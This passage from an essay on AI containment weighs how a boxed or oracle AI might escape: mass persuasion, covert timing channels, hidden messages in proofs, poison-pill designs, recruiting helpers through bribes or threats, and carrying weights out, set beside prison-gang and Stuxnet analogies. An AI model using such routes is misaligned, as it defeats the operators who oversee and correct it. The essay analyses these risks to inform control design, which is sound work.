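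Speed therefore helps an AI persuade, even at a tiny fraction of the ratio Vinge imagined. The benefit seems to come more from volume than from deeper thought. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, compared with 12 when slowed down, and across the experiment's conditions the number of claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved. Gatekeepers could limit the length and frequency of messages, though this would not reduce the time a fast mind has to prepare each one.

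The same experiments support Vinge's assumption that listeners can't check what they hear, at least while they are listening. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up. But these listeners were chatting online and had no duty to verify anything. A gatekeeper could spend a week looking up a claim or asking a colleague about it. Yudkowsky's rules allow such a delay only as a jump forward in the story.

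### Opinions and rules

A gatekeeper is in a very different position from a survey participant. Participants could change their opinions without consequence, and nobody had asked them to defend those opinions. The gatekeeper has already decided on an answer, knows that the AI may argue against it, and can expect punishment for giving in. An average shift of 10 points may also consist of many small movements that change nobody's decision, since someone whose agreement with releasing the AI rises from 5 to 15 out of 100 still refuses.

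However, of the people who initially opposed the position they heard argued, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. The questions were mostly about public policy, on which many people don't have firm views.

AI models can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 people in which models asked them to sign real petitions with their names and e-mail addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The debaters' study included a fundraising contest in which participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, an AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, while professional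 fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

Yet how well a model or strategy changed opinions did not predict how well it got signatures. Telling a model to argue with information about the issue was one of the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. This suggests that a gatekeeper who already half wants to release the AI is a greater worry than a firm opponent whom the AI must win over with arguments. The comparison with a gatekeeper is limited, though, because signing a petition takes a minute and breaks no rule, and no one in these experiments was asked to do something their job forbade.

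How long persuasion lasts matters less for a gatekeeper than for a voter. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the debating and fundraising experiments again five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline is a problem for a campaign that wants votes next year, but a gatekeeper only has to agree for long enough to let the AI out, and changing their mind afterwards may not be enough to contain it again.

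### One gatekeeper or a million listeners

An AI that talks to one gatekeeper needs that person to give in. An AI that talks to many people needs only some of them. Suppose each conversation has a chance *p* of getting the listener to do what the AI wants. If the conversations are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* listeners does it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person has a one in 10,000 chance of complying, a single gatekeeper is a very good barrier. Among 10,000 listeners, the chance that at least one complies is 63%. Among a million, about a hundred people would comply. Most of them couldn't release the AI, because they have no access to its host, but they could send money, pass on messages or run errands for it. The AI could ignore wary listeners instead of trying to persuade them.

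The same arithmetic applies when there are several gatekeepers. If each of ten gatekeepers has a 10% chance of giving in and any one of them can release the AI, the chance of a release is 65%. If three gatekeepers must all agree, it is 0.1%. That last figure would really be higher, because an argument that works on one gatekeeper is more likely to work on the next. Yudkowsky suggested games against a committee but said he had no time to run them.

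An AI with a million users may also persuade few of them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could have been chance, although a finer scale showed a small effect. In another group, a single open conversation on the subject moved support by 21 points.

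The subject came up in only 3.4% of the first group's conversations, and four in ten of its members never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Those who did encounter it changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation. Users also rated their chatbot as more biased than people with the ordinary chatbot rated theirs, and were less willing to keep using it. An AI trying to influence the public would therefore be more persuasive if it argued more openly, but also easier to detect. Small effects can still matter when there are many users, since 1% of ten million users is 100,000 people.

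The gatekeeper in a role-play has promised to keep talking for two hours, so the AI has one person's full attention. A public chatbot has less of each person's attention but talks to many more people, and the size of its host limits how many it can reach. At 18 tokens a second, the pocket computer would need about 22 seconds to write a reply as long as those in the debating experiment, or roughly two and a half minutes to write all its replies in a conversation. Handling one reply at a time, it could hold about 600 such conversations a day and would take four and a half years to reach a million people. About 1,600 copies on similar machines could do it in a day.

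## An oracle that may only answer questions

The AI models in those experiments could write almost anything. An oracle AI may only answer questions, and its operators can restrict each answer to a number, a choice from a list, or yes or no. Tighter restrictions give the AI less opportunity to persuade anyone, but they also make it less useful.

### What an oracle gives up

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes a basic set-up in which the AI has no arms or tools and exchanges only text messages with people. Its operators can add a metal enclosure, a concrete bunker, and explosives that a gatekeeper can set off. Armstrong trusted simple barriers more than clever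 ones, since an AI might defeat an electronic lock but cannot physically break through a wall.

These barriers don't control the content of the answers. An oracle could talk its way out, as in the role-plays, or design a brilliant technology with a hidden harmful feature, which Armstrong calls a "poison pill". It could also, without deceiving anyone, become so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off. If hospitals and power companies organise their work around an oracle's good answers, its off switch still works, but using it becomes very disruptive.

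Armstrong nevertheless considers oracles safer than unrestricted AIs. The box removes the many ways an AI with access to factories could free itself. People with opposing politics could also agree that a safe oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately, whereas they would disagree about what values an AI that acts in the world should have. Operators can also add checks, such as resetting the oracle after each question or putting the same question to several oracles that can't communicate.

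Operators can also test a random sample of answers. Armstrong suggests asking only questions that people could eventually solve themselves, and choosing which answers to test after the oracle has given them. If 1,000 randomly chosen answers are all correct, the operators can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the oracle's answers are wrong, however many it has given. But if it has given a million, nearly 3,000 could still be wrong. If only one of the million is harmful, the sample has a 0.1% chance of including it. Sampling can therefore reveal frequent errors, but it would probably miss an oracle that lies only on the few questions that matter most.

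### Counting the possible answers

If an oracle chooses one of *N* possible answers, the choice carries at most this much information:

bits = log₂ *N*

Each additional bit doubles the number of different messages that the oracle can send.

| What the oracle may output | Bits | Possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 2 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 1.6 | 3 |
| A probability to three decimal places | 10 | about 1,000 |
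| Twenty yes/no answers | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| A text of 1,000 words | about 48,000 | a number with some 14,450 digits |

The last row assumes 6,000 characters, including spaces, at 8 bits each. Accepting only ordinary English would reduce the figure, because most strings of characters aren't sentences, but even a tenth of it would be 4,800 bits.

A narrow channel is a strong barrier to copying an AI's weights. At one yes/no answer a second, copying the 5.1-gigabyte phone model described earlier would take about 1,300 years. The same channel is a much weaker barrier to persuasion or instructions, because a 1,000-word message would take only 13 hours if people kept asking questions and put the answers together.

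The count must include every difference between answers that an observer can detect. If the oracle answers yes or no and can choose which second of a given minute to answer in, it can send 120 different messages, or nearly 7 bits. The timing is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described, and the operators can close it by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

### What one bit can decide

The number of bits in an AI's answer limits how many outcomes it can choose between, but not how much those outcomes differ. Suppose a company has decided to build a £500 million factory if its oracle answers yes, and to drop the plan if it answers no. That one bit determines whether hundreds of people get jobs and whether a field becomes an industrial site. A 48,000-bit essay about the factory changes nothing if nobody reads it. The single bit matters because a powerful company has committed to acting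 on it.

The people asking still have some control because they choose what each answer will lead to. The company can check beforehand that either outcome is acceptable, and the oracle can't use its one bit to order something else. This protection weakens when people ask many questions. Twenty such decisions have about a million possible combinations of outcomes, and Armstrong warns that an oracle could use its answers to push human development in a particular direction.

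### The low-bandwidth oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs meant to be safe even if the oracle is extremely intelligent and some message it could send would lead people to release it. One of them, the low-bandwidth oracle, must choose from a list of answers that the operators have good reason to think are safe.

In one example, the list contains companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle has to pick the one whose shares will do best over the next week. The operators then give it a reward of (*N* − *r*) ÷ (*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of companies and *r* is the chosen company's rank. With 32 companies, the answer contains 5 bits of information, and the reward is 1 for the best choice, 0.71 for the tenth best and 0 for the worst.

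The oracle must maximize only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Using two oracles can create the same problem. If each gives a 5-bit answer, the operators may have checked each oracle's 32 possible answers but not the 1,024 possible pairs. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend verifying and rewarding the first oracle's answer before asking the second oracle anything.

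The stock example also shows that giving a short answer can make it true. If investors buy shares in a company because the oracle named it, the price rises, and the oracle has partly determined which company does best. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same after an answer is announced. This excludes many of the questions people most want advice on.

### The counterfactual oracle

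Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design removes the reward for influencing people and allows answers of any length. On a few randomly chosen occasions, called erasures, nobody sees the oracle's answer. An automated system later compares the answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. On all other occasions, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. It therefore gets the most reward by predicting what would happen if nobody read the prediction.

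To encourage honest estimates, the operators can set the reward after an erasure to the negative squared error, −(*F* − *o*)², where *F* is the true value and *o* is the oracle's answer. This reward is highest on average when *o* is the expected value of *F*.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. In their simulation, publishing a prediction changes the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would earn 6 when nobody sees the prediction, the oracle learns to answer 6, but publishing that answer raises the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. With training, the network's error disappeared when its predictions were erased but not when they were published.

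An oracle rewarded for being right after publication would answer 10.5, because that is the only prediction that comes true (4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5). The counterfactual design gives up this accuracy so that the oracle gains nothing by steering the outcome. Its answer still influences the company, raising the profit from 6 to 7.8, but the oracle did not choose the answer for that effect.

Sometimes people want a prediction to turn out wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks an oracle about future dangers hopes to prevent them.

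The design has practical drawbacks. The automated system must be able to find the correct answer, so operators who ask whether a medical treatment works have to test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle expected that, its answer would describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's prediction. More fundamentally, the design's safety depends on training an AI that seeks only the intended reward. If the AI has some other goal, it can pursue that goal in answers of any length.

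Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, while people who ask a question intend to read the reply. But a question about what will happen after they read it can have several correct answers. In Heitzig's example, investors will read an oracle's estimate of a start-up's chance of success. If announcing 10% makes 10% correct and announcing 90% makes 90% correct, the oracle determines the company's chance of success by choosing which estimate to announce.

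Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range calculated by a fixed rule. In simple cases, one end of the range is the prediction that would hold if people were told nothing, and the other is the prediction reached by repeatedly correcting for the prediction's own effect. For the company above, the range would be 6 to 10.5. Investors would still react to it, but the oracle could not choose what to report.

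A more recent approach tries to prevent the AI from having a stake in the outcome. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor on a fixed set of data, without rewarding it for the effects of its answers. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, provided that such predictors are rare to begin with and that training doesn't favour them. The proof does not cover honest mistakes or people who use accurate predictions to do harm.

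### Safe but useless

On the web page for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no oracle design can be both safe and useful in the way people hope. They agree that developers could confine an AI perfectly by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them, but say it would be "safe, but useless". To get a cure for cancer or a new technology from the AI, developers have to open a channel, and the AI can use the same channel to cause harm.

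Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that the AI may talk only to one person, Alice, who is supposed to turn its ideas into technology. If no human could have invented the technology, Alice will have to do many things that she doesn't fully understand. She then acts for the AI in the physical world. The AI doesn't need to persuade her to break any rule, because building what it designs is her job. The physical box no longer matters, because whatever Alice builds is outside it.

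The argument depends on Alice being unable to check the design. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to examining a machine built by aliens with a strong motive to deceive her. Many useful answers are much easier to check. Finding two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check the product with one multiplication, without having to trust the source.

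Computer-checked proofs extend this to very hard problems. The AI writes its proof in a formal language, and a separate, much simpler program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Alice doesn't have to understand the proof or trust the AI, but she needs a reliable checker and must make sure that the formal statement means what she intended.

A proof may also contain a hidden message, because a theorem usually has many valid proofs and the AI can choose among them. Alice can avoid this by having the checking program delete the proof after reporting only whether it is valid. She receives one bit, but that bit may settle a question that has been open for decades. The AI can still deliberately withhold a proof, and she can't tell this from an honest failure to find one. A correct result can also be dangerous, such as one that reveals how to break a widely used encryption method.

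Most of what people want from a very capable AI is harder to check than a proof, which only has to be valid. A drug, for example, also has to be free of unwanted effects. A clinical trial can measure whether it shrinks tumours over five years, but may miss a harm that appears after ten or that nobody thought to look for. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right about inventions that people must build or swallow before they know all their effects. But they go too far in claiming that people lose the safety as soon as they let the AI affect the world, because people lose it only to the extent that they have to take the answers on trust.

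### Watching an AI in a simulated world

Chalmers considered a form of confinement in which developers create the AI inside a simulated world and watch what it does there, without asking it questions. The AI could act freely in the simulation but not on anything outside. If it proved harmless, developers could gradually give it access to the real world.

However, an AI can influence people who only watch it. If it knew enough about human psychology, it could get its observers to release it through its behavior in the simulation, without addressing them. Chalmers concluded that developers would have to stop information from getting in as well as out. They could not talk to the AI or give it human writing, and they would have to remove any quirks in the simulation that might reveal something about its designers. Armstrong had similar doubts about limiting what an oracle learns, since even the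 questions people ask it contain information about them.

Chalmers thought a superintelligence would almost certainly escape a simulation if it wanted to, but that the simulation could still be useful for studying earlier, weaker systems. Developers could also slow the simulation down to give themselves more time. Today's language models don't meet his conditions, because they learn from huge amounts of human writing before anyone confines them.

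### What the impossibility theorem proves

A gatekeeper would have an easier job with a program that could predict whether running an AI will harm anyone. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can do this correctly in every case. As explained earlier, the proof adds a harmful step to the end of a harmless program, so predicting the harm requires predicting whether the harmless program finishes.

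Turing showed that no program can always predict whether a given program will finish, and there is a short proof. Suppose a program called Halt could. Someone could then write a program that runs Halt on its own code and does the opposite of what Halt predicts, running forever if Halt predicts that it will finish and finishing if Halt predicts that it won't. Halt is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

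Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example of a program whose safety is hard to predict. The program searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that no such number exists. If the conjecture is true, the program is safe. Running it for a million steps reveals no violation, but doesn't establish that there will never be one.

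The theorem is about prediction and does not imply that a particular sealed machine must leak. Alfonseca and colleagues call an AI containable if a control strategy can stop it whenever there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise. Burying the computer in concrete doesn't meet this definition because it also stops harmless actions. Their proof assumes that isolation works, since the first part of the combined program is harmless only because it can't affect the outside world while it runs. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) describes the theorem as a limit on recognising a superintelligence's harmful intent in advance.

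Engineers verify particular programs for some critical uses, such as train scheduling, by restricting which programs and inputs are allowed. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this could work for a superintelligence, which would need to run any kind of program and take in information about the whole world. They accept that approximate methods might make the error rate very small, but not zero.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, draw a more hopeful conclusion. If developers build an AI so that it always finishes, a computer can in principle test every possible input. That takes about a million tests for 20-bit inputs, but for 1,000-word questions the number of tests has some 14,450 digits, so nobody could complete them. Melo and colleagues suggest checking each output as it appears and replacing any unacceptable one with a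 harmless default. This requires a program that can recognise an unacceptable output, and Alice has the same difficulty recognising one in a design she doesn't understand.

In practice, few programs may be as hard to check as those in the proofs. Pérez-Acle ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and found that the problem comes from programs designed to defeat the check, not from typical ones. This is less reassuring if the program was written by an AI that wants to get past the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper can still avoid admitting any harmful program by refusing everything it can't verify, but Pérez-Acle proves that any such gatekeeper must also refuse some harmless programs.

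## Prisoners who command gangs from their cells

Even a one-bit answer can have large effects if somebody powerful has committed to acting on it. Imprisoned gang leaders similarly rely on people outside to carry out their orders, because they can't leave the building themselves.

Writers on AI risk often compare a confined AI to these prisoners. *Why can’t we just “put the AI in a box”*, an answer on the introductory website AISafety.info, mentions people who "control drug empires from the inside" to illustrate how hard it is to box an intelligent agent. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention crime bosses in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, another page on their book's website. Chris Said (2023) bases an essay, *The El Chapo model of AI containment*, on Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, who bribed the staff of a Mexican prison and escaped. Said writes that Guzmán kept leading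 the Sinaloa drug cartel from prison through surrogates.

Guzmán is a weaker example than he first appears, because his brother Arturo ran the cartel in his absence. The cartel's survival shows that it stayed loyal to him, but not how much of its business he directed. The evidence is better for the Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC, or First Command of the Capital), a Brazilian gang run from prison, because police have seized some of its records.

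### How the PCC formed

A handful of inmates founded the PCC in prison in São Paulo state in 1993, the year after military police killed 111 prisoners at Carandiru prison. *Legitimacy in Criminal Governance* (Lessing and Denyer Willis, 2019) describes how it eliminated its rivals by force and then won inmates over by banning theft and rape, helping the poorest with food and medicine, and bargaining for better conditions. The authorities moved its leaders to other prisons to weaken it, but this helped it spread. By 2018 it had about 29,000 members, and it controlled more than 135 prisons in São Paulo state alone.

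So people can build an organisation after being confined. But the PCC's founders lived among thousands of potential recruits with a common enemy, and could hurt anyone who refused to cooperate. Recruits who finished their sentences went home as members. An AI alone on its host has no fellow inmates and would have to find its first recruits through whatever channel its operators allow.

### The attacks of May 2006

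In May 2006 the authorities in São Paulo apparently knew that a large prison uprising was planned and tried to prevent it by isolating the leaders, according to Inter Press Service. An account published by vLex describes an attempt to move 765 PCC members, including eight leaders, to a maximum-security prison. The leaders responded by using smuggled mobile phones to coordinate prison revolts and street attacks on police, banks and buses. Lessing and Denyer Willis write that São Paulo came to a standstill for four days, until officials met face to face with the gang's imprisoned leader, Marcola.

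Counts of the revolts differ, partly because they cover different areas. Adorno and Salla, in *Organized criminality in prisons and the attacks of the PCC*, report revolts in 73 prisons in São Paulo state. Amnesty International (2006) reports 82 riots across several states, and Lessing and Denyer Willis report revolts in more than 90 prisons. Amnesty International also counts 299 attacks, and cites official reports that 42 law-enforcement officers and four civilians died in them and that police killed 92 suspects.

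Coroners' reports show a much higher overall toll, with 439 people shot dead in the state between 12 and 20 May, far more than in the weeks before or after. The PCC did not kill all of them. Harvard Law School's *Report documents role of state violence and corruption in organized crime* describes a wave of police reprisals after the attacks and evidence in 122 killings that police had executed the victims. The prisoners' orders therefore led to killings they had not ordered and could not control.

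Orders like these need very little bandwidth. A standard text message holds 160 characters, or 1,120 bits, which is enough to tell people to start an attack they have already prepared. Adorno and Salla describe leaders who used phones, clandestine telephone exchanges and messengers to issue orders and, soon afterwards, suspend them. The same method had worked in 2001, when the gang coordinated revolts in 29 prisons at once. They argue that 2006 was different because the gang had a solid support network outside the prisons.

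### What the leaders had to decide

A committee of leaders, most of them in a single prison, ran the PCC. It approved expulsions, cancelled bad debts and sent circulars to all members, but it left most daily business to people who held posts outside. Lessing and Denyer Willis examined computer files and a handwritten notebook that police seized in 2012 from a PCC bookkeeper and a PCC disciplinarian.

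The part of the gang covered by the files supplied drugs on credit to about 500 dealers in 89 towns and cities. It bought crack for 6,500 reais a kilogram and charged dealers 8,500. If a fraction *d* of the debt is never repaid, the gang breaks even, before its other expenses, when:

8,500 × (1 − *d*) = 6,500

This gives *d* = 23.5%. Lessing and Denyer Willis estimate that between 14% and 27% went unpaid, and most of their estimates are below the break-even point. The dealers were scattered and could easily have kept the money, so the fairly low default rate suggests the gang had real authority over them.

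It rarely used violence to get this money back. Of 203 punishments in the files, only one, an execution, was physical, and most were suspensions of 15 to 20 days. A suspension hurt because the gang kept a record that other members could check. In January 2012 the leaders announced in a message of a few sentences that anyone with overdue debts after 20 February would be suspended automatically, so they no longer had to decide hundreds of cases separately.

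The state's policies also helped the leaders, because a dealer in São Paulo had a good chance of eventually going to prison and needing the PCC's protection there. David Skarbek's *Governance and Prison Gangs* (2011) describes a similar arrangement in Los Angeles, where the Mexican Mafia, a prison gang, can extort street dealers because it has so much control over jail inmates.

These files cover one region for about a year, and the gang may not have recorded all its violence. Scholars disagree about whether members obey mainly out of fear or because they agree with the gang's rules. Not everyone obeyed. Of 63 people expelled over debts, 27 had fled their home towns and the gang could not find them.

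### Restricting the channel in Italy

Italy holds mafia prisoners behind similar walls but allows some of them much less contact than others. Article 41-bis of its prison law lets the justice minister suspend the normal rules for people convicted of mafia crimes, to stop them communicating with their organisations. *A proposito di 41 bis* (dalla Chiesa, 2023) traces the measure to a law that parliament passed in August 1992, weeks after the Mafia murdered the judge Paolo Borsellino. Each order initially lasts four years, and the minister can extend it by two years at a time. About 730 people were under the regime in early 2023, according to The Local's *'41-bis': Italy's harsh prison regime under new scrutiny after anarchist protests* (2023).

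The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Morabito v. Italy* (2025) lists the restrictions on Giuseppe Morabito, a convicted mafia leader. He could not use the telephone, and only his family could visit him, a limited number of times. Staff could monitor his letters with a judge's permission. He could receive only limited money and parcels, and he could spend at most two hours a day outdoors, in a group of no more than four.

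The argument that the regime works is based more on experience than on measurement. Caselli (2023), in *Nel regno della necessità*, calls it a fundamental tool against the Mafia on the basis of its history. Caselli was Palermo's chief prosecutor in the 1990s, so his opinion is informed but hardly neutral.

Prisoners one step below 41-bis, in ordinary high security, provide some indirect evidence. Olivo's *In carcere c'è campo* reports that investigators in Palermo found mafia prisoners at this level giving orders through encrypted phones. The prison service had bought 47 jammers, but they proved unusable, and it went back to searching cells. Prima Pagina News' *Mafia* (2025) reports that police raided the Palermo Mafia, whose members had been meeting in an encrypted chat, in February 2025. The police had warrants for 163 people, 33 of them already in custody.

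In July 2026 Palermo's chief prosecutor, Maurizio De Lucia, said that mafiosi receive phones within hours of entering prison, some delivered by drone. Staff had found 297 phones in two Palermo prisons in 18 months, and De Lucia assumed that many more had got through. The justice minister, Carlo Nordio, accused him of insulting the prison police and said that a magistrate should not generalise from isolated cases to the whole country. Messina Antiusura (2026), an Italian anti-usury group, reports the phone count and both men's remarks.

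Taking away phones therefore probably limits a boss's command more than the walls do. The comparison is rough, because the minister chooses the most dangerous bosses for 41-bis and staff also watch them more closely in other ways. Investigators would also miss any orders that these bosses hid well enough.

Some communication still gets through the regime. Marini, in *Report Decries Use of Solitary Confinement in Italian Prisons*, claims that the communication it is meant to prevent happens daily, but gives no figures and does not distinguish talk between inmates from orders to people outside. In Morabito's case, an Italian court found that he received news during family visits and made hidden references to people in his old organisation. A hidden reference is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described, since guards can hear every word and still miss the message. But the court did not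 find that he had given an order this way.

When deciding whether to extend the regime, Italian judges consider the prisoner's associates outside as well as what he can say. A boss with no followers left would have nobody to command, even if he had a telephone. The minister justified Morabito's restrictions partly by pointing out that his group was still active. The Italian Ministry of Justice (2025) cited a similar ruling on Giovanni Riina, son of the Sicilian boss Salvatore Riina. A court kept him under 41-bis because he might restore links with a part of the organisation that was still active.

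Strict isolation also harms prisoners. Italy's prison ombudsman has criticised the solitary confinement and the near-automatic renewal of restrictions. The European Court ruled that Italy had subjected Morabito, who was about 90 and had dementia, to inhuman and degrading treatment by extending his restrictions without adequate reasons.

Brazil had tried isolation before the 2006 attacks. A December 2003 law allowed prisons to keep inmates who led revolts alone in a cell for 22 hours a day, for up to 360 days. Adorno and Salla argue that such measures strengthened the PCC by giving its members a shared grievance, while most prisons remained too poorly controlled to stop it organising. By 2006 the gang could treat its leaders' isolation as a reason to attack. It is safest to cut off a leader's communications before there are followers who know what to do when that happens.

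### Whether a confined AI is in the same position

A newly confined AI has no members who owe it money and no reputation for punishing traitors. This makes its threats much weaker than a gang leader's. Suppose obeying an order costs someone *c*, punishment for refusing would cost them *L*, and they think the chance of punishment is *p*. Fear alone makes them obey only if:

*p* × *L* > *c*

If obeying costs someone £100 and the punishment for refusing would cost them £10,000, the threat works once the chance of punishment, *p*, exceeds 1%. Each loyal follower can raise *p* for everyone else, which is why large gangs find it easy to threaten people. An AI with no followers and no other means of punishing anyone starts with *p* near zero, however frightening its messages are.

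Said suggests that an AI could start by bribing or threatening a few workers and then use them to control others. In this scenario, borrowed from the writer Holden Karnofsky, companies have already let AIs manage their money and help with physical security, so the AI gets its first means of reward and punishment from its owners. The scenario is a reason to worry about what companies let an AI control, but it doesn't explain how an AI without those powers would recruit anyone.

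An AI might instead attract supporters without threatening them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, although the model had not tried to organise them. Asking a company to restore a product is much easier than committing a crime for it, so this is only weak evidence that people would obey an AI. But it does show that people can want a model to stay on before it asks them for anything. An AI with money could also hire people who feel no loyalty to it, a possibility that the later case of the shopkeeper tests.

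Once it had helpers, an AI could manage them with less organisation than the PCC needed. Marcola can hold only a few conversations at a time, so the gang relies on regional managers and bookkeepers. Even the pocket computer described earlier could hold about 600 text conversations a day, enough for one with each of the 500 dealers in the seized files. Faster thinking would help an AI plan and answer questions, but it wouldn't shorten its helpers' drives across São Paulo. Said adds that a chatbot can talk to anyone on the internet, whereas Guzmán could reach only a few people.

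Prisoners are also harder to isolate than a computer. They need food, doctors and lawyers, and they live alongside other inmates. A computer needs none of this contact, so its operators could isolate it more strictly than Italy isolates its mafia bosses. São Paulo's prison system had one employee for every five prisoners in 2006, compared with one for every two in 1994. Guzmán's escape is evidence about a prison whose staff took bribes. Said notes that Guzmán is now in a maximum-security prison in Colorado, and wants AI security to be at least that strict.

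But an AI's operators, unlike prison authorities, have a reason to let it communicate. A gang leader has to get orders past the guards, and Italy would lose nothing if Morabito never sent another message. A company that confines an AI usually wants its answers, so the company's staff may follow the AI's advice without being loyal to it or afraid of it, as Alice does in Yudkowsky and Soares's example.

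## Stuxnet, the software that damaged an isolated plant

Industrial machinery doesn't have to understand a command or decide to obey it, as the people who carry out a gang leader's orders do. If a command to run reaches the computer that controls a motor, the motor turns, whoever sent the command. Stuxnet was sabotage software that broke uranium centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian plant whose control systems had no internet connection. It was discovered in 2010, and the United States and Israel reportedly built it. Stuxnet followed instructions written in advance and was not an AI, so it shows what code can do to machinery with no intelligence directing it on site.

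### From code to a broken rotor

Natanz enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, whose rotors normally turn 63,000 times a minute. Iran used an old centrifuge design that often broke even in normal operation. The plant linked the centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades, and ran them with programmable logic controllers, which are small industrial computers that read sensors and operate valves and motors.

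*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) divides an attack like Stuxnet into three layers. The software spreads through ordinary computers, then alters what the controllers do, and the controllers' altered commands make the machinery damage itself.

Stuxnet had two main versions. The first was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), and was designed to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. The second ran the rotors too fast for a few minutes and, about a month later, slowed them down sharply. The operators' screens would have kept showing normal values. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard the rotors change speed if they had taken off their ear protection.

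### Crossing the air gap

The air gap prevented the attackers from sending anything directly to the controllers. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, reason that the software must have travelled on a removable drive. Staff may have unknowingly carried it in from their own infected computers, and this could have taken months.

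Stuxnet recorded the location and type of every computer it infected. The security company Symantec used these records to trace 12,000 infections back to five starting points, according to a news report reposted by the blogger ohomen171 (2011). Symantec also found that the attackers had targeted particular organisations in Iran three times between June 2009 and May 2010.

The attackers may have used a recruit to carry the first version into Natanz. Two press investigations found that the Dutch intelligence service recruited a man with access to the plant, but they differ on who he was. Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* reports that the journalists who broke the story in 2019 believed he was Iranian, while the newspaper de Volkskrant later named a Dutch engineer. SecurityWeek adds that it is unclear whether the engineer knew exactly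 what he was doing. Langner infers that the attackers had lost their trusted carrier by the time of the second version, because that version could spread by itself.

Langner thinks that people who responded to Stuxnet by recommending air gaps had misunderstood the attack. The air gap did not keep the software out, but it made the attack harder. The attackers needed someone to carry the software in, and they could not count on controlling it once it was inside, so they had to work out beforehand what it should do. Letting it spread by itself also made it easier to find. It reached roughly 100,000 computers worldwide, and in 2010 a Belarusian antivirus company, VirusBlokAda, came across it.

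Unlike Stuxnet, which had to get into an isolated machine, a confined AI has to get something out of one. But memory sticks can carry files both ways, and even a cheap one would hold the 5-gigabyte phone model described earlier.

### Centrifuges lost and time lost

Albright and colleagues concluded from international inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The number installed peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. Zetter (2011) gives later estimates of 1,000 to 2,000 replacements over a few months, compared with a normal rate of about 800 a year. At that rate, Iran would have replaced about 200 in three months, so perhaps 800 to 1,800 of the replacements were due to Stuxnet.

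Something else may have broken some or all of these centrifuges. Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, but they could not rule out badly made parts as the cause or confirm that Natanz used the motor equipment that Stuxnet looked for. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges". The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said the country had caught the virus before it did any harm.

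Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme differ even more. Langner put it at two years. American officials put it at 18 months to two years, according to *Stuxnet: The World's First Cyber... Boomerang?* (Inquiries Journal). *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) puts it at less than three months. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence of any impact circumstantial and argues that the 2009 version of Stuxnet may have benefited Iran overall.

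A rough calculation shows how much delay the broken machines alone could have caused:

months of production lost = centrifuges out of use × months out of use ÷ centrifuges working

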